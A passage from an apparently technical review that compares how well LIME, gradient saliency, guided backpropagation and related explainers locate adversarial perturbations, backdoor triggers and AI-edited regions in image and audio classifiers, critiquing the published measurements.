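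Segmentation also mattered a great deal in other comparisons. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) varied the parts of RISE, a related method that also hides random areas. The segmentation affected the quality score, but the formula for turning the network's outputs into importance values hardly did. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images. Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas that people had marked. The network may not have used those areas, so this is evidence about how plausible the explanations look to people.

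A newer approach uses a large pretrained segmentation model to outline whole objects. In a gorilla example in *Beyond Pixels* (2024), these segments gave steadier coefficients over eight runs than most standard segmentation algorithms did. The standard Watershed algorithm was also fairly steady, but only because most of its segments were too broad. Object outlines would probably help more if an attacker had changed a whole object than if they had changed an arbitrary piece of background.

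### What replaces a hidden segment

LIME's coefficients depend on what replaces the hidden segments. If the fill colour closely resembles the original segment, hiding the segment barely changes the picture and the coefficient may be near zero, even if the network relies on that part. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fills, including black and several kinds of average colour, on a photograph that Inception v3 classified as "band-aid". LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

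This weakness can be an advantage when the region was attacked. If the attack changed a patch of uniform blue sky, the patch's average colour is almost the same as the clean sky's, because the small positive and negative changes largely cancel. Hiding the patch with its average colour therefore nearly restores the clean image, and its coefficient measures the effect of the perturbation alone. With a black fill, the coefficient would also include the effect of putting a black patch in the sky. On a textured blossom, even the average colour removes petals along with the perturbation, so the coefficient combines the effects of both.

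A picture with half its segments replaced by flat patches is also unlike anything in the training data. Lindl and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a neural network's internal features for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. They made five partly hidden copies of each of 10,000 photographs. The distance from the originals was 30.5 when the gaps were filled with average colours, but 6.7 when LaMa, an image-generating network, filled them to match their surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) had already proposed filling the gaps with a generator, but the older one it used scored 56.5, worse than average colours.

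Realistic fills also have problems. LaMa sometimes redrew a hidden object from traces left at its edges. In one case it restored three rose hips until Lindl and colleagues enlarged the hidden area by a few pixels. Explanations took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4 and varied slightly more between runs. They scored better on a measure of how well the network recognises a crop around the marked area, but the photographs had not been attacked. Filling an attacked region with plausible clean content would come closer to undoing the attack than a flat patch does, at least where the region has texture.

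A localised attack optimises its perturbation for one intact picture, so hiding the surroundings creates a separate problem. With half the picture hidden, the perturbation may no longer work, and the target's probability may stay near zero whether or not the attacked segment is visible. LIME would then have little variation to fit. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes this failure on an ordinary photograph of a hyena. As the number of superpixels grew, the network's outputs for the masked copies varied less, the coefficients shrank, and no part of the image stood out.

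### Repeated runs

The copies are random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because it weights the copies. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen tested this in *SAM* (2020) on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 50 SLIC segments, ran LIME with five random seeds, and compared the first map with the other four using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The score averaged 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. It averaged 0.71 and 0.67 for adversarially trained versions of the two networks, but the paper's other similarity measures did not consistently favour those versions.

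The seed also affected how accurately LIME's maps located the main object. On ResNet-50, Bansal and colleagues measured an average location error of 0.30, and the error for a single image varied between seeds with an average standard deviation of 0.16.

Changing the number of segments made one accuracy score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. This ratio is a poor guide to a single picture, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the score over all the images before comparing settings. Random differences between seeds largely cancel in such an average, while a change in the number of segments can shift the scores of many images in the same direction.

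Repeated LIME runs appear to agree better in newer measurements on photographs, partly because the test is less demanding. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times with its default settings on each of 100 ImageNet images and compared only the order of the ten strongest segments. Their agreement score averaged 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.88 between pairs of runs. The structural similarity score, by contrast, covers the whole map, including segments with coefficients close to zero, whose order is mostly noise.

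With fair coin tosses and equal weights, the random error in a coefficient is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of copies and s is the standard deviation of the linear model's prediction errors. Halving the random error therefore takes four times as many copies. If s is 0.3, the error is 0.019 with 1,000 copies and 0.027 with the 512 that Hoedt and colleagues used for photographs. They chose 512 to save time, and used 8,192 for audio. Region D's coefficient of 0.51 is much larger than either error, but two segments with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 may easily swap places in the ranking.

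Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report how they generated such copies, because the meaning of an explanation depends on that choice. The number of segments in the explanation also matters. If quickshift divided the photographs of Göpfert and colleagues into about 60 segments, their largest explanations, with 20 segments, contained a third of the total, and the last segments added may have been selected mainly because of the random seed.

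## What the tests on attacked images found

Two research groups have compared explainers on attacked inputs. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do, because the groups attacked the inputs differently and judged the explainers by different standards. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and LIME all find a substantial part of the attacked region. A group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz concluded, first for audio and then for photographs, that explainers have trouble finding the parts of an input that matter. On photographs, both groups got their best results with LIME, at least when its segments followed the colours of the image.

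### Localised attacks on Inception v3

Göpfert and colleagues took 112 photographs themselves, to be sure that Inception v3 had not seen any of them in training. Their localised attacks succeeded 608 times, or between five and six times per photograph. With 20 explanation sizes per attack, they had 12,160 explanations from each explainer to rank from 1 (best) to 3:

| Explainer | Mean rank, Jaccard index | Mean rank, Hamming likeness |
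|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Gradient saliency | 2.58 | 2.59 |

An explainer's mean rank is 1 plus the average number of rivals that beat it. On the Jaccard index, an average of 0.36 rivals beat LIME, so LIME beat each rival in at least 64% of the comparisons. Gradient saliency lost to an average of 1.58 rivals. LIME can account for at most 1 of them, so guided backpropagation beat gradient saliency in at least 58% of the comparisons. Ties could shift these figures slightly. The order is fairly clear for these photographs, although the paper gives no significance test and the 12,160 comparisons are far from independent.

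The two columns differ slightly, probably because the competing explanations were not always exactly equal in size or because the two rankings treated ties differently. The differences are too small to affect the order.

These ranks do not show how much of an attacked region any explainer found, and the preprint gives no average overlap for the 608 attacks. It plots the overlap for only one attacked photograph. For that photograph, the Jaccard index peaked at a fairly small explanation size, and randomly chosen pixels scored very low. Among the published numbers, only this example supports the claim that all three explainers do clearly better than random.

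The example may also be easy. Göpfert and colleagues segmented this photograph by hand so that the attack covered exactly one blossom, whereas an algorithm chose the regions for the main test. A whole blossom usually has a distinct colour and a sharp outline, so LIME's own segments probably fit it better than an arbitrary piece of leaf or soil.

Judging "a substantial part" also requires a random baseline at each explanation size. If LIME's top 20 segments cover a third of a photograph, marking a third of the pixels at random will also cover about a third of the attacked region. An average over the 608 attacks, compared with that baseline at every size, would have shown whether the explainers do better than chance. Without it, the experiment supports the ranking of the three explainers much better than it supports the claim about how well they work.

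Göpfert and colleagues attributed the ranking to a focus on "semantics rather than mere gradients" in guided backpropagation and LIME. This is doubtful for LIME. Its default segmentation and the one used to choose the attacked regions both group pixels by colour, so they probably share many borders. That would give LIME an advantage unrelated to the meaning of the picture.

### LIME on a singing detector

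Praher and colleagues tested only LIME, on a convolutional network that detects singing in music excerpts about 1.6 seconds long. They divided each spectrogram into 20 equal rectangles (four frequency bands by five time segments), which LIME hid or showed as it would superpixels.

They began with clearly visible changes. Earlier work had shown that drawing on a spectrogram could fool a predecessor of this network, so they drew shapes on spectrograms of excerpts that had no singing until the network detected singing. In their examples, LIME's top three rectangles picked out the drawings, and its linear model fitted the network's outputs relatively well. They remarked that a researcher could have stopped there and trusted LIME.

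The next perturbations were ones that a listener should not notice. The attack, a version of C&W, succeeded on 60.5% of excerpts when it changed the sound recording and on 28.4% when it changed the spectrogram directly. From each of 16 test songs, Praher and colleagues drew ten successful attacks that hid singing from the network and ten that made it detect singing where there was none. They then measured label-flip rates for different sets of rectangles:

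| Attack on | Change of prediction | LIME's top three rectangles | All rectangles with positive LIME weights | As many rectangles, chosen by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | No singing to singing | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Recording | Singing to no singing | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram | No singing to singing | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectrogram | Singing to no singing | 32% | 44% | 55% |

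The last two columns compare equal numbers of rectangles, and the magnitude baseline did better than LIME in every row. It also did better for almost every fixed number of rectangles from 1 to 20. These results make it harder to attribute LIME's low figures for three rectangles only to three being too few. LIME's label-flip rate came close to 100% only when it could choose nearly all the rectangles.

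The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the perturbation itself, but its success shows that more effective sets of rectangles existed. In the second row, for example, LIME's choice failed in 51% of cases, compared with 26% for the baseline's set of the same size.

LIME trailed the baseline by more when the attack hid singing (25 and 11 percentage points) than when it created singing (13 and 7). This may be because an attack can hide singing by cancelling the evidence for it. A rectangle that has lost its evidence may contribute nothing to the prediction "no singing", even though changing it caused that prediction, so LIME would be unlikely to rank it highly. Praher and colleagues did not test this explanation.

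LIME had an easier task in the segment-recovery test, because only one, three or five rectangles kept their perturbation. It ranked the perturbed rectangle first in fewer than half the excerpts when there was only one, and rarely found all of them when there were three or five.

A random guess would find a single rectangle out of 20 5% of the time, so LIME probably did much better than chance here. The sample was small, though. When Hoedt and colleagues repeated this analysis in their later paper, they had 52 excerpts with one perturbed rectangle, 146 with three and 215 with five.

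Praher and colleagues also checked whether a user could tell LIME's right answers from its wrong ones using the R² of its linear model. The average R² was only slightly higher when LIME had found the perturbed rectangle than when it had missed it, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that LIME has found the right segment.

### Whole-image attacks on five classifiers

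In an expanded study in *Neural Computing and Applications*, Hoedt and colleagues turned to photographs and compared 13 explainers. Four were LIME, integrated gradients, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation. The other nine each combined one of the three gradient-based methods with SmoothGrad, VarGrad or a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them.

They attacked the ImageNet validation images on five networks with targeted PGD, changing pixels anywhere in each image. Accuracy fell from between 57% and 77% to below 0.4%. The attacks almost never failed, so this test avoids one weakness of the localised test, whose results are missing nearly half of the possible attacks.

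For a tenth of the images, 5,000 per network, they measured the label-flip rate with each explainer's top three segments. The table gives the rates in percent, with SLIC superpixels first and rectangles second:

| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 / 41.1 | 52.2 / 38.9 | 60.2 / 43.8 | 57.8 / 41.5 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 / 28.1 | 40.9 / 27.7 | 49.4 / 31.8 | 40.6 / 27.7 |
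| ResNet-50 | 44.7 / 17.5 | 27.2 / 15.6 | 36.2 / 17.6 | 27.1 / 15.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 / 13.9 | 22.4 / 13.0 | 19.4 / 9.3 | 22.8 / 12.3 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 / 15.1 | 28.1 / 15.0 | 27.9 / 13.0 | 26.5 / 14.5 |

With superpixels, LIME ranked first on every network. Hoedt and colleagues noted that LIME, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency ranked in the same order as in the localised test on every network except DenseNet161, where guided backpropagation came last. The match is weakest on Inception v3, the network that Göpfert and colleagues used, where guided backpropagation led gradient saliency by 1.4 percentage points. With 5,000 images, each rate has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation led by 9.1 points, which is far too much to be due to chance.

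With rectangles, LIME lost its lead and no method was clearly best. Guided backpropagation was ahead on AlexNet and VGG16 and level with LIME on ResNet-50. On Inception v3, all four methods scored between 13.0% and 15.1%, with guided backpropagation last.

Much of the difference between superpixels and rectangles comes from area, because three superpixels cover more of an image than three rectangles do. Hoedt and colleagues also restored the same percentage of segments for each, which makes the areas roughly comparable. LIME still did better with superpixels, but integrated gradients and gradient saliency did better with rectangles. The larger area therefore probably explains those two methods' higher rates with superpixels in the table, while LIME also benefits from superpixels in some other way.

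### Smoothing and simpler networks

On Inception v3, smoothing gradient saliency narrowed LIME's lead with superpixels and reversed it with rectangles. With superpixels, VarGrad raised the label-flip rate from 26.5% to 36.7%, 4.2 points below LIME. With rectangles, the squared version of SmoothGrad raised it from 14.5% to 18.2%, above LIME's 15.1%. Whether LIME beats gradient maps on this network therefore depends on which gradient map and segments the experimenter chooses.

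With superpixels, SmoothGrad helped gradient saliency and integrated gradients on ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3, but it made both worse on AlexNet. It lowered the rate for guided backpropagation on all five networks, for example from 60.2% to 49.6% on AlexNet. Guided backpropagation already removes much of the speckle that smoothing is meant to average out, so the added noise may hurt more than it helps.

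Hoedt and colleagues observed that all the explainers did best on AlexNet and next best on VGG16, and suggested that the predictions of simpler networks are easier to explain. However, the attack on AlexNet could change each pixel value by up to twice as much as the attacks on the other networks, and any three segments of a stronger perturbation are more likely to change a prediction. This difference cannot explain why the explainers did next best on VGG16, because the attack on VGG16 had the same limit as the attacks on the remaining networks.

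A label-flip rate also depends on how confident the network was in its original prediction. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of the clean images correctly, and a network that often gives several classes similar scores will change its prediction after a smaller change to the image. To separate these effects from the quality of the explanations, one would need to divide each explainer's rate by the rate for the best possible three segments on the same network.

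With superpixels, all four unsmoothed explainers slightly outperformed the magnitude baseline on AlexNet and Inception v3, but only LIME did on DenseNet161. The paper's conclusion that all the explainers at least surpass the baseline on images is therefore somewhat overstated.

LIME scored below this baseline on audio and above it on photographs. However, the audio was attacked with C&W and the photographs with PGD, and the baseline is harder to beat after C&W, so these results don't show that LIME works better on photographs. Running the same attack on both kinds of input would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

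### Finding the perturbed segments

Hoedt and colleagues repeated the segment-recovery test on photographs. When only one segment was perturbed, every explainer on Inception v3 missed it in most images. Results were slightly better with superpixels than with rectangles. The explainers usually did a little better without smoothing, although smoothing had raised several label-flip rates on the same network.

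With three or five perturbed segments, the explainers tended to find between one and three of them and rarely found all. Whether this is better than chance depends heavily on the number of segments in the image. Suppose that an image has 11 superpixels and that an explainer chooses at random:

| Perturbed segments, and guesses allowed | Average number found by chance | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all |
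|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 66% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 99% | 0.2% |

With five perturbed superpixels, random choice finds between one and three of them 92% of the time, so finding that many is almost no evidence that an explainer works. The test with a single perturbed segment is much more informative, because success is unlikely to be due to chance and the correct answer is easy to state.

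Even that answer is not always what a faithful explainer should give. The perturbation in the single segment is part of an attack on the whole image, and that part did not have to change the prediction by itself. If it does, the network was probably already close to changing its prediction, and other parts of the clean image may already have supported the new class.

In an invented example, the new class's logit starts 0.2 below the original class's. Segment A contributes −1.2 to the difference (new minus original), C contributes +1, and D contributes nothing. The perturbation adds 0.3 to D's contribution, which raises the total to +0.1 and is the only cause of the changed prediction. But C still contributes more than three times as much to the new class as D does, so LIME should rank C first, which will count as a failure in the recovery test.

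Getting a photograph of flowers classified as "wolf spider" by changing one region is a larger task. The attack continues until the region supplies whatever the target class lacked, so the region is more likely to contribute more to the classification than any other part of the image. This could make the localised attacks of Göpfert and colleagues easier to find than the fragments in the Linz experiments, even though LIME's segments matched the borders of the fragments but not those of the attacked regions.

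An experimenter could test this explanation by using LIME's own segments as the attacked regions, running a full localised attack in one segment at a time, and counting how often LIME ranks that segment first. If the recovery rate were much higher than for fragments of the same size, weak perturbations would explain many of the earlier misses. If it stayed below half, the misses would point more clearly to limitations in LIME.

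### Better than chance, but often wrong

The two groups also asked different questions. Göpfert and colleagues asked whether explainers reveal anything substantial about an attack's location and which explainer reveals the most. They compared the explainers with random pixels and with each other. Hoedt and colleagues addressed a much stronger claim from the abstract of the original LIME paper, that the method can faithfully explain the predictions of any classifier. They presented the failures they found as counterexamples, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even if LIME works well on average.

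A method that picks the right segment out of 20 in 40% of cases does eight times as well as chance, but it is still wrong more often than right. A researcher choosing between explainers would care about the improvement over chance, while somebody relying on one explanation of one photograph would care about how often the method is wrong.

Some of the counterexamples are stronger than others. In the recovery test, an explainer may miss the perturbed segment and still describe the network correctly, as the example with C and D shows. The same kind of evidence, from parts of the input that were not attacked, can also lower the explainer's label-flip rate. The audio comparison with equal numbers of rectangles shows that LIME often overlooked more effective parts of the perturbation, but it does not prove that LIME misjudged what supported the final prediction.

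The Linz results are still a serious problem for the claim that explainers find a substantial part of the attacked region. They cover five image classifiers and one audio network, including the network used in the original test. Misses were common even when the explainer had to identify only one of a small number of segments. Both sets of experiments support a narrower claim, that LIME tends to do best when segments follow the image's colours and that its lead over gradient methods shrinks or disappears when the segments are rectangles.

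### Visible patches on vision transformers

All of these image experiments used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much information each square takes from each of the others. A small attacked area can therefore influence distant parts of the image within a single layer.

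Nobody appears to have repeated the localised test with LIME, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency on such networks. The nearest experiments use visible patches. *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019) has a suitable design for comparing explainers. It placed patches at random positions and angles, kept only the images that the network then assigned to the patch's target class, and measured how well each explanation covered the patch. Random placement avoids the problem in the test by Karmon and colleagues, which put every patch in the same corner.

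In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared two vision transformers, DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, with convolutional networks of similar size. They trained both models in each pair the same way, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the results. The transformers divided each 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

The attack replaced one or more of these squares with noise optimised to make the original class less likely. The noise could take any valid pixel value. With one square, about half a percent of the image, the attack fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. With four squares, the rates were 100% and 87.2%.

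Gu and colleagues then computed gradient saliency for the wrong class that the network predicted. They measured how much of the map's total value lay inside the attacked square and how often the highest value in the whole map did. The chance level is the square's share of the image, and all figures are percentages:

| Network | Share of total value, 16 × 16 | Highest value inside, 16 × 16 | Share of total value, 32 × 32 | Highest value inside, 32 × 32 |
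|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| ResNet50 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 2.08 | 0.61 |
| DeiT-small | 2.21 | 9.63 | 6.31 | 12.53 |
| ResNet18 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.33 | 6.49 | 4.97 | 10.16 |

On ResNet50, the attacked square contained almost exactly the share of saliency expected from its area, and the highest value fell inside it less often than it would by chance. The results for ResNet18 were worse. These findings agree with the results for corner patches on Inception v3, and they are evidence against any general claim that gradient saliency finds attacks on convolutional networks better than random choice. They do not directly contradict the localised test, which used faint perturbations in larger regions and a fixed target class.

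On DeiT-small, the 16 by 16 square held more than four times its proportional share of the map's total. The highest value fell inside the square about 19 times as often as expected by chance, but more than 90% of the maps had their highest value elsewhere. Gu and colleagues also applied Attention Rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers to the image, and it highlighted the attacked squares in their examples. They concluded that the patches mislead these networks by drawing their attention away from the object.

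If so, gradient saliency may locate attacks better on transformers because the attacks work differently there, and the ranking of explainers from convolutional networks might not carry over. There is some support for the concern about rankings in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 explainers on 1,000 ordinary photographs, using one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. The study ranked the explainers on each network by how often a map's highest point lay inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

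LIME scored higher than gradient saliency on six of the eight networks, including ResNet-50 (0.94 against 0.82) and the standard transformer ViT-B/16 (0.87 against 0.65). The two tied on the seventh, and gradient saliency scored higher on the eighth. The boxes were so large that a random point landed inside one 61% of the time, so these scores are less impressive than they look. LIME may also have benefited because every pixel in its top segment tied for the highest value. Nishankar and colleagues also used a stricter score, the share of a map's total value inside the object's exact outline, but did not compute it for LIME.

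Guided backpropagation was not among the 13 methods. Its rule applies at ReLUs, but the standard vision transformer instead uses GELU, a smooth function that lets small negative values through. To repeat the three-way comparison on that network, researchers would first have to define a guided rule for GELU.

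## Tests with backdoor triggers and edited regions

An adversarial attack changes one image but not the network. In a backdoor attack, someone trains the network to give a fixed wrong class whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the backdoor trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Whoever plants the backdoor knows where the trigger is in each test image, so they can check whether an explainer highlights it as the cause of the wrong class. Photographs with a known edited region allow a similar check, at least for networks meant to detect editing.

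### Planting a trigger

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used backdoors to test seven explainers, including gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and LIME. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued the training with a mixture of ordinary and altered images. An altered image was

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

where Δ holds the trigger's pixel values and M is the same kind of mask as in a localised attack. Each altered image got the target class as its label. The trigger replaces pixels outright, so people can see it.

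One test used 36 backdoored networks built from VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half had one target class and a grey square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The rest had eight target classes each, with eight triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. In half of each group the trigger was always in the bottom right corner, and in the other half its position was random.

The grey squares produced the target class in 82% to 100% of images. The extra training also lowered accuracy on clean images, by about two percentage points for VGG16, up to eight for ResNet-50 and up to 14.5 for AlexNet. It therefore changed more than the networks' response to the trigger, so an explainer may behave differently on the original and backdoored networks for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

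### A stronger cause with uncertain borders

A backdoor trigger is, in one respect, a better ground truth for testing an explainer than a region changed by a localised attack. After such an attack, evidence elsewhere in the image may still matter. In the four-region example, the untouched region C contributed +1 and region D contributed +3. A trigger has to outweigh the evidence in almost any photograph, so training should make its contribution much larger. If D contributed +20 instead, C would hardly matter, and an explainer that ranked C first would clearly be wrong.

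A trigger is also an imperfect ground truth because the network may have learned only part of it. Lin and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 version of their paper that a network may not rely on the whole trigger, so an explainer's output may be correct even if it marks only half the trigger. In one example, an explainer located a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels it missed were enough to keep the network predicting the wrong class.

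The network may also respond to patterns that nobody planted. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this during training by repeatedly searching for other patterns that set off the backdoor and training the network not to respond to them. The planted pattern should then more closely match what the network detects.

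Triggers can also be ordinary objects. In the benchmark behind *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), one trigger was a fork, which was meant to make the network predict "cicada" but did so only 30.8% of the time. The competition report describes finding planted triggers as a basic sanity check for interpretability tools. That seems right for explainers too, since finding a conspicuous trigger that reliably controls the prediction is only a modest success and missing it is a serious failure.

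Backdoors allow a control that adversarial attacks do not, because the experimenter has the network as it was before backdoor training. The experimenter can add the grey square to a photograph and run the explainer on the original network for the target class. If the explainer also marks the square in this test, it is responding to a conspicuous object rather than to the backdoor. This control would be most useful for guided backpropagation, which tends to reproduce edges whether or not they affect the prediction.

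### Boxes, overlap and recovery

Lin and colleagues turned each attribution map into a rectangle by running an edge detector on the map and drawing the smallest box that contained all the detected edges. Their overlap score is the Jaccard index of this box and the box around the trigger.

The boxes remove much of the advantage that compact maps have in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A gradient map that marks only scattered points around a grey square can still produce a box that fits the square exactly. But one stray spot can make the score very low. Suppose a map perfectly marks a 20 by 20 trigger in the corner of a 224 by 224 image, but also marks a speck at the centre. The box then stretches from the corner to the centre and covers 12,544 pixels. Only 400 of them belong to the trigger, so the overlap is 0.03.

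The recovering rate instead measures the effect on the network. Lin and colleagues replaced all the pixels inside the explainer's box with those of the clean image and counted how often the network then predicted the correct class. Because the replacement pixels come from the original photograph, this avoids the unnatural black or grey patches that ordinary removal tests leave. A third score, the recovering difference, is the share of pixels that still differ from the clean image after the replacement.

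Both recovery scores reward large boxes. A box around the whole picture would restore the clean image completely and get nearly perfect recovery scores, but it would not show where the trigger was. This affects the published results for the 20 by 20 corner trigger on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM had a recovering rate of 1.00 but an overlap of only 0.16. If its boxes contained the whole trigger, they typically covered about six times the trigger's area.

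### How the order changes

The three explainers rank differently even for a single trigger. These are the results for the 40 by 40 grey square in the corner, with the overlap first and the recovering rate second:

| Network | Gradient saliency | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.49 / 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.20 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.68 |
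| AlexNet | 0.47 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.86 |

Guided backpropagation is far ahead on ResNet-50 but last on AlexNet. Lin and colleagues concluded that no explainer was best for every network. Averaging their published figures over groups of networks shows that the position of the trigger and the choice of score matter as well:

| Networks | Score | Gradient saliency | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
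|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with a grey square in the corner | Overlap | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 9 with a grey square at random positions | Overlap | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 9 with a grey square at random positions | Recovering rate | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 18 with eight triggers each | Overlap | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 18 with eight triggers each | Recovering rate | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

LIME ranked first on overlap when the grey square was in the corner, but last when the square was placed at random positions. For the networks with eight triggers, the two scores ranked the methods in exactly opposite orders. Removing the area LIME marked almost always took out enough of the trigger to restore the correct class, but LIME's boxes fitted the trigger worst.

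According to the paper's abstract, only one explainer, a black-box method, could uncover the entire trigger. This is a fair summary of LIME's recovering rates, but its overlap scores suggest that it often uncovered a good deal of the surrounding photograph too. On the six networks whose triggers differed in shape, LIME's overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, the lowest of the three explainers every time.

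Gradient saliency on VGG16 was particularly poor at locating larger triggers. As the corner square grew from 20 to 60 pixels a side, the recovering rate fell from 0.73 to 0.24, because the maps increasingly marked only the square's edges. *MISA* (2021), a paper on a backdoor defence, similarly reports that pixel-level attributions approximate a trigger poorly if it is large, central or spread out.

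Some of the figures are also uncertain. Lin and colleagues drew 100 test images and explained only those on which the trigger worked. For triggers of different shapes at random positions, every recovering rate is a multiple of 1/4 for VGG16 and of 1/7 for ResNet-50, so those two rows may rest on as few as four and seven images, respectively.

### Visible and invisible triggers

The benchmark BackX, from *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), also restores clean pixels in the regions that an attribution map highlights. The paper warns that comparisons between explainers can depend on how the experimenter processes the maps and on which of the network's outputs the maps explain. If two explainers use different settings, those settings may account for the difference in their results.

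BackX includes a visible trigger, Blend, which mixes a fixed pattern into the image, and an invisible one, ISSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image. Invisible triggers are closer to adversarial perturbations, since an explainer cannot find them by marking whatever looks out of place. The nine explainers in the benchmark include plain gradients but not LIME or guided backpropagation, so its ranking cannot show how the three methods compare.

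### Heatmaps over a detector of AI images

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates whether a product-review photograph came from an image generator. They collected 368 sets of images to test whether an attribution map could serve as evidence when someone appeals the network's verdict. Each set contained an original photograph, a version that an AI tool had edited in one place, and a mask of the area the tool was asked to change.

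Even when we know which region of an image was edited, the edit causes the network's classification only if the network responds to it. In a backdoor test, the experimenter can discard images on which the trigger fails. Kuturin and colleagues instead compared two detectors that responded very differently to edits. The first classified 96 out of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its attribution maps did better than a random map. The second recognised 142 of 368 edits, against 19 for the first, and 12 of its 17 maps beat the random one on a sample of 200 edited photographs. The same methods produced the maps for both detectors, so the first result was weak evidence about the methods themselves.

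For this comparison, they blurred parts of the photograph in the order given by the map and measured the average drop in the detector's raw score. They also used average precision to measure how well each map ranked the edited pixels above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the fraction of the picture that was edited.

Overlap alone could easily have made three of the 17 maps look like good explanations, so the study needed controls.

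A map with a bright spot at the centre scored 0.46 on average precision, a map of the photograph's edges scored 0.38, and a map of the network's raw attention weights scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for a random map. On 60 fully generated photographs, however, blurring the areas these maps marked lowered the detector's score less, on average, than blurring random areas.

The central spot and the edge map were controls, and neither uses the detector. The central spot does well because people and editing tools tend to put things near the middle of a picture. An explainer that favored the center would also score well, whatever the network computed. The table compares the controls with some of the other maps. The two middle columns give each map's advantage over a random map in the blurring test, and an asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

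| Map | Blurring test, edited photographs | Blurring test, generated photographs | Average precision on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central spot | +0.037* | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | +0.015* | −0.037* | 0.380 |
| Occlusion (blurs one square at a time) | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| The same with superpixels | +0.135 | +0.037* | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 |

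Occlusion found parts of the picture that mattered to the detector, but it ranked the edited pixels much less accurately than the central spot did. A test that used only the edit masks would therefore have wrongly rated the central spot above occlusion.

Kuturin and colleagues left out LIME because of how much computation it needs, and did not test plain gradients or guided backpropagation. Of the methods they did test, the superpixel method is the closest to LIME. It ranked the edited pixels more than twice as well as SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, but its lead in the blurring test was tiny. It did worse than both on fully generated photographs, where the evidence is spread over the whole picture.

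The central spot's advantage depended on the size of the edit. Kuturin and colleagues combined three region-based maps, and the combined map scored 0.336 on small edits, against 0.290 for the central spot. On the eight largest edits the central spot scored higher, at 0.925 against 0.743, because an edit that fills much of the picture almost has to include the middle.

The masks were also less exact than those of a localised attack. Comparing the photographs before and after editing showed that some tools had changed much more than the requested area. The median share of changed pixels outside the mask was 34.5% for one generator, and 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. In 37 of the 368 cases, more of the change was outside the mask than inside it. An explainer that correctly marked changes outside the mask would therefore receive a lower score.

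The blurring test may favour occlusion, which also works by blurring. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced the blur with the average colour on the first detector, the region-based maps went from worse than random to better than random. None of those differences was statistically clear, and they did not repeat the check on the second detector.

### Which results carry over

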